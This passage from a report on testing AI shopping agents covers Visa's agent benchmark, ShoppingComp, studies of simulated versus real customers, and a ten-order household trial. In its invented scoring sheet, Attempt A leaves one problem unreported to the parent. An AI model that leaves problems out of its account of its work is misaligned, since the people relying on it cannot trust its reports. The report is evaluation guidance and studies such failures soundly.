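In one scenario, the shopper wants a TV, mentions that a relative recommended a brand, and has a membership with a supplier. The agent has to find out the budget and other needs, such as gaming features and support for a video format the family uses. If no product fits, the agent should buy nothing.

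An agent passed only if it uncovered every requirement and then made the right decision, so a lucky guess counted as a failure. This standard is stricter than EComAgentBench's, where an agent could get credit for meeting a hidden requirement by chance.

The agents passed 57.2% of their runs overall. According to Visa's release, each agent attempted each of 15 scenarios three times, for a total of 45 runs. The top score of 82% matches 37 passes out of 45 (82.2%). Roberts reports 15 shopping expeditions per agent, but 15 runs can't produce that score, because 12 passes would be 80% and 13 would be 87%.

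| Agent | Pass rate | Passes out of 45 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Gemini and Muse agents | 82% | 37 each | 69–91% |
| A Claude agent, third | 76% | 34 | 61–86% |
| An OpenAI agent, sixth | 64% | 29 | 50–77% |
| Lowest-scoring agent | 29% | 13 | 18–43% |

The intervals, calculated here with the standard Wilson formula, show roughly which long-run success rates fit each result. They treat each agent's 45 runs as independent, although each scenario was run three times. If an agent's three attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, it would have only 15 independent results, and the leaders' interval would widen to 57–94%. The Claude agent trails the leaders by only three runs, which could easily be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the 24-run gap between the best and worst agents.

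Agents passed all three attempts at a scenario 34.2% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent 57.2% chance of success, that rate would be 19%. The actual rate was higher because some agents were better than others and some scenarios were probably easier. The results were still erratic, since Visa's 57.2% and 34.2% figures imply that at least a third of agent-scenario pairs had both a pass and a failure.

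About 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase, and these made up 23% of all runs. Some of those purchases may have suited the shopper, since an agent could pick the right TV without uncovering every need.

The five agents that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Uncovering every need was a condition for passing, so this gap doesn't prove that better questions lead to better purchases. The five most expensive agents passed more often than the five cheapest (67.1% of runs compared with 50.2%), but they still failed about a third of the time.

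*Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026) covers Visa's announcement in Taiwan a week later and gives an overall pass rate of 56.6%, with 33% for passing all three attempts. The overall rate differs from the earlier one by about six runs out of 990, which is too small a difference to change any conclusion.

Visa has a commercial interest in these results, as it did in those of its survey on trust in AI payments. Its release presents Visa's own services for AI agents as an answer to the lack of trust, and Digital Commerce 360's *Visa signals AI checkout could soon go mainstream* (2025) reports that more than 100 partners were building on Visa's platform. The counts may still be right, and Visa lets anyone watch replays of the attempts. But Visa also chose the scenarios, so a store shouldn't rely on the ranking until somebody else has repeated the test.

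The 57% isn't an estimate for groceries either, because each run involved one product and stopped before checkout. The household's order has about forty products and needs a delivery slot.

### ShoppingComp and the low human score

A test also needs a human score, because a low result may mean only that the task is hard. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people on 145 tasks involving real products on the open web. Language models wrote 55 of the requests from real product specifications, and people checked them. Experts wrote another 42 from their knowledge of what customers need. The remaining 48 contain a safety trap, such as a request that would lead someone to install an appliance dangerously.

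For the product searches, researchers at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, prepared lists of products that met every requirement. In a search for a gaming mouse, only 3 of 34 candidates qualified. Precision is the share of an agent's recommendations that are on the list, and recall is the share of listed products that the agent found.

| Who searched | Precision | Recall | F1 | Safety checks passed |
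|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.52 | 24.58 | 30.02 | 77.08 |
| Human annotators | 39.41 | 20.83 | 27.25 | 60.41 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 17.66 | 30.89 | 22.47 | 37.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.51 | 26.01 | 17.76 | 35.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.33 | 16.38 | 15.82 | 28.33 |

The task asks for every suitable product, while a shopper needs only one, so the experts' score of 30.02% doesn't mean they would choose badly in seven out of ten shopping trips. Choosing a suitable product that the researchers missed would also count as a mistake. The score is therefore more useful for comparing people with agents than for estimating how often either would satisfy a customer.

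Even that comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because the researchers removed questions that most of the tested agents had answered correctly. This lowers the agents' scores and probably exaggerates the gap between them and the experts.

GPT-5.2 found slightly more of the listed products than the experts did, but only about one in seven of its recommendations was on the list. For a household, such poor filtering is a worse fault than a narrow search, because the agent will buy only one granola, and a long list that includes the right one is no use.

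The safety results are easier to interpret. The experts passed 37 of the 48 checks, so most were clearly possible to pass, while GPT-5.2 passed 17 on average. The experts still missed 11, which suggests that parents can't rely on a quick last look at the cart to catch nuts.

A language model graded the answers and agreed with people on 84% of the questions about products. With a different grader, the share of requirements that products met fell by 11 to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of the three models compared stayed the same. GPT-5.2 is a year old, so these figures don't show how well current agents would do.

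### What simulated shoppers get wrong

Visa used a simulated shopper, as most tests of this kind do, because people are slow and expensive. A simulated shopper never gets tired, gives consistent answers and usually starts with exact preferences. In COSHOP, however, the simulated shoppers form their preferences during the conversation.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's success rate changes when language models play the customers instead of people. It used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, and 31 language models then played the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

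The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might mention only a return and a first name. Similarly, if the agent asks what kind of granola the family likes, a simulated parent might bring up the allergy, but a real one might answer only "crunchy".

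Simulators can also make an agent look worse. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) grouped 18 τ-bench shopping tasks by how often GPT-4o solved them with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with the simulator, but only 39% of the time on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs. Some of the gap between simulated and human results would appear even with a perfect simulator, because chance has a large effect with only five runs per task and three tasks at each success rate.

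An assistant's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. With the same agent, the success rate on the full set of shopping tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A store that tests two assistants with different simulators could mistake that gap for a difference between the assistants.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent served some people better than others, a difference that testing with a single simulated shopper would not reveal. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 percentage points.

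People in both studies were playing roles, so they knew their goals too. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a language model each conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. Real customers who never bought anything showed resistance in 25.1% of their actual next messages, but their simulated versions did so in only 13.5%. The simulated versions were also nearly twice as likely to keep considering the offer.

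Telling the simulator that it could lose interest barely helped, because it then made the eventual buyers too reluctant. Selling a matchmaking service is very different from shopping for groceries, but a parent can also lose patience and stop replying after the fourth question about cereal. An agent that has practiced only with patient simulators won't have learned how to handle that.

Automatic grading often disagrees with people's judgment. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 33% of the runs that passed the automatic check as unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the runs that failed it as successful. This is partly because the automatic check misses what people care about, as the researchers argue, but a customer can also be satisfied because they haven't noticed a mistake. A good test needs both a person's opinion and a check of the facts.

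Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank in the same order both times, the simulated results are more convincing.

### Regret after the purchase

A shopper can approve a basket and regret it later. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026), a Retail Dive article, covers a September survey by SmartCustomer in which some people regretted following AI's advice on what to buy. People also regret things they chose without help, so regret counts against AI only if it is more common when people follow AI's advice.

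Consumers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest, according to *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). This rate is less bad than it sounds, because someone who looks at three suggestions and buys one has rejected two-thirds of them and may be perfectly happy.

AI may also keep shoppers from buying some products they would regret. EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* cites a survey by Envision Horizons in which 50.9% of people who shop with AI had decided against a product because an assistant raised concerns. The survey doesn't show whether those concerns were justified.

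The groceries people regret buying are often the ones nobody eats. A household can measure this regret by checking, a week after delivery, what it threw away and what it wouldn't buy again.

### A trial with ten past shops

A family can test an assistant over a few evenings, using orders whose good and bad points the family already knows. A developer can run the same test with more families.

1. Choose ten past orders. Most should be ordinary weeks, but include a week with guests, a tight budget and a product that sold out.
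2. For each order, write the short message that a parent might have typed and a separate sheet of facts that a good basket depends on. Leave at least three of those facts out of the message.
3. Vary where the agent can find the missing facts. In five orders, for example, put the allergy in the profile. In the other five, reveal it only if the agent asks.
4. Decide in advance what counts as success, including what "healthier" means.
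5. Have a person play the shopper. They should answer briefly, say "I don't know" when that is true, reject one suggestion and stop replying if the questions become annoying.
6. Stop each run before payment and clear the agent's memory, including its notes on the family. Otherwise, an allergy it discovers in one order will help it in the next.
7. Repeat three of the orders three more times each, to see whether the agent gets all four attempts right.

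For two or three of the orders, another family member should also fill a cart from the same message and facts on the same day. This gives the trial a human score and avoids comparing today's prices with those on an old receipt.

The scoring sheet below shows two invented attempts at the household's order.

| What to check | Score | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree nuts | Pass or fail | Fail | Pass |
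| Enough vegetarian dinners | Pass or fail | Pass | Pass |
| Delivery on Thursday evening | Pass or fail | Pass | Pass |
| Total near $150, with fees | 0–2 | 2 ($146) | 1 ($159) |
| Healthier than last week | 0–2 | 2 | 1 |
| Something nice for Saturday | 0–2 | 2 | 2 |
| No unneeded rice or pasta | 0–2 | 2 | 2 |
| Items the family would keep | Out of 40 | 38 | 35 |
| Questions asked, and how many helped | Count | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |
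| Parent's time, including checking | Minutes | 4 | 11 |
| Problems the agent didn't report | Count | 1 | 0 |
| **Result** | | **Fail** | **Pass, 6 out of 8** |

Attempt A is cheaper, healthier and quicker, and more of its items suit the family, but it fails because of the nuts. If a store's website caused a failure, the tester should note that next to the result.

Ten orders are enough to catch an agent that often forgets the allergy, but too few to show that an agent is safe. Even if none of the ten baskets contains nuts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence level that it is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 independent orders without a failure. A family can't run that many, so it should keep the automatic ingredient check even after a trial with no failures.
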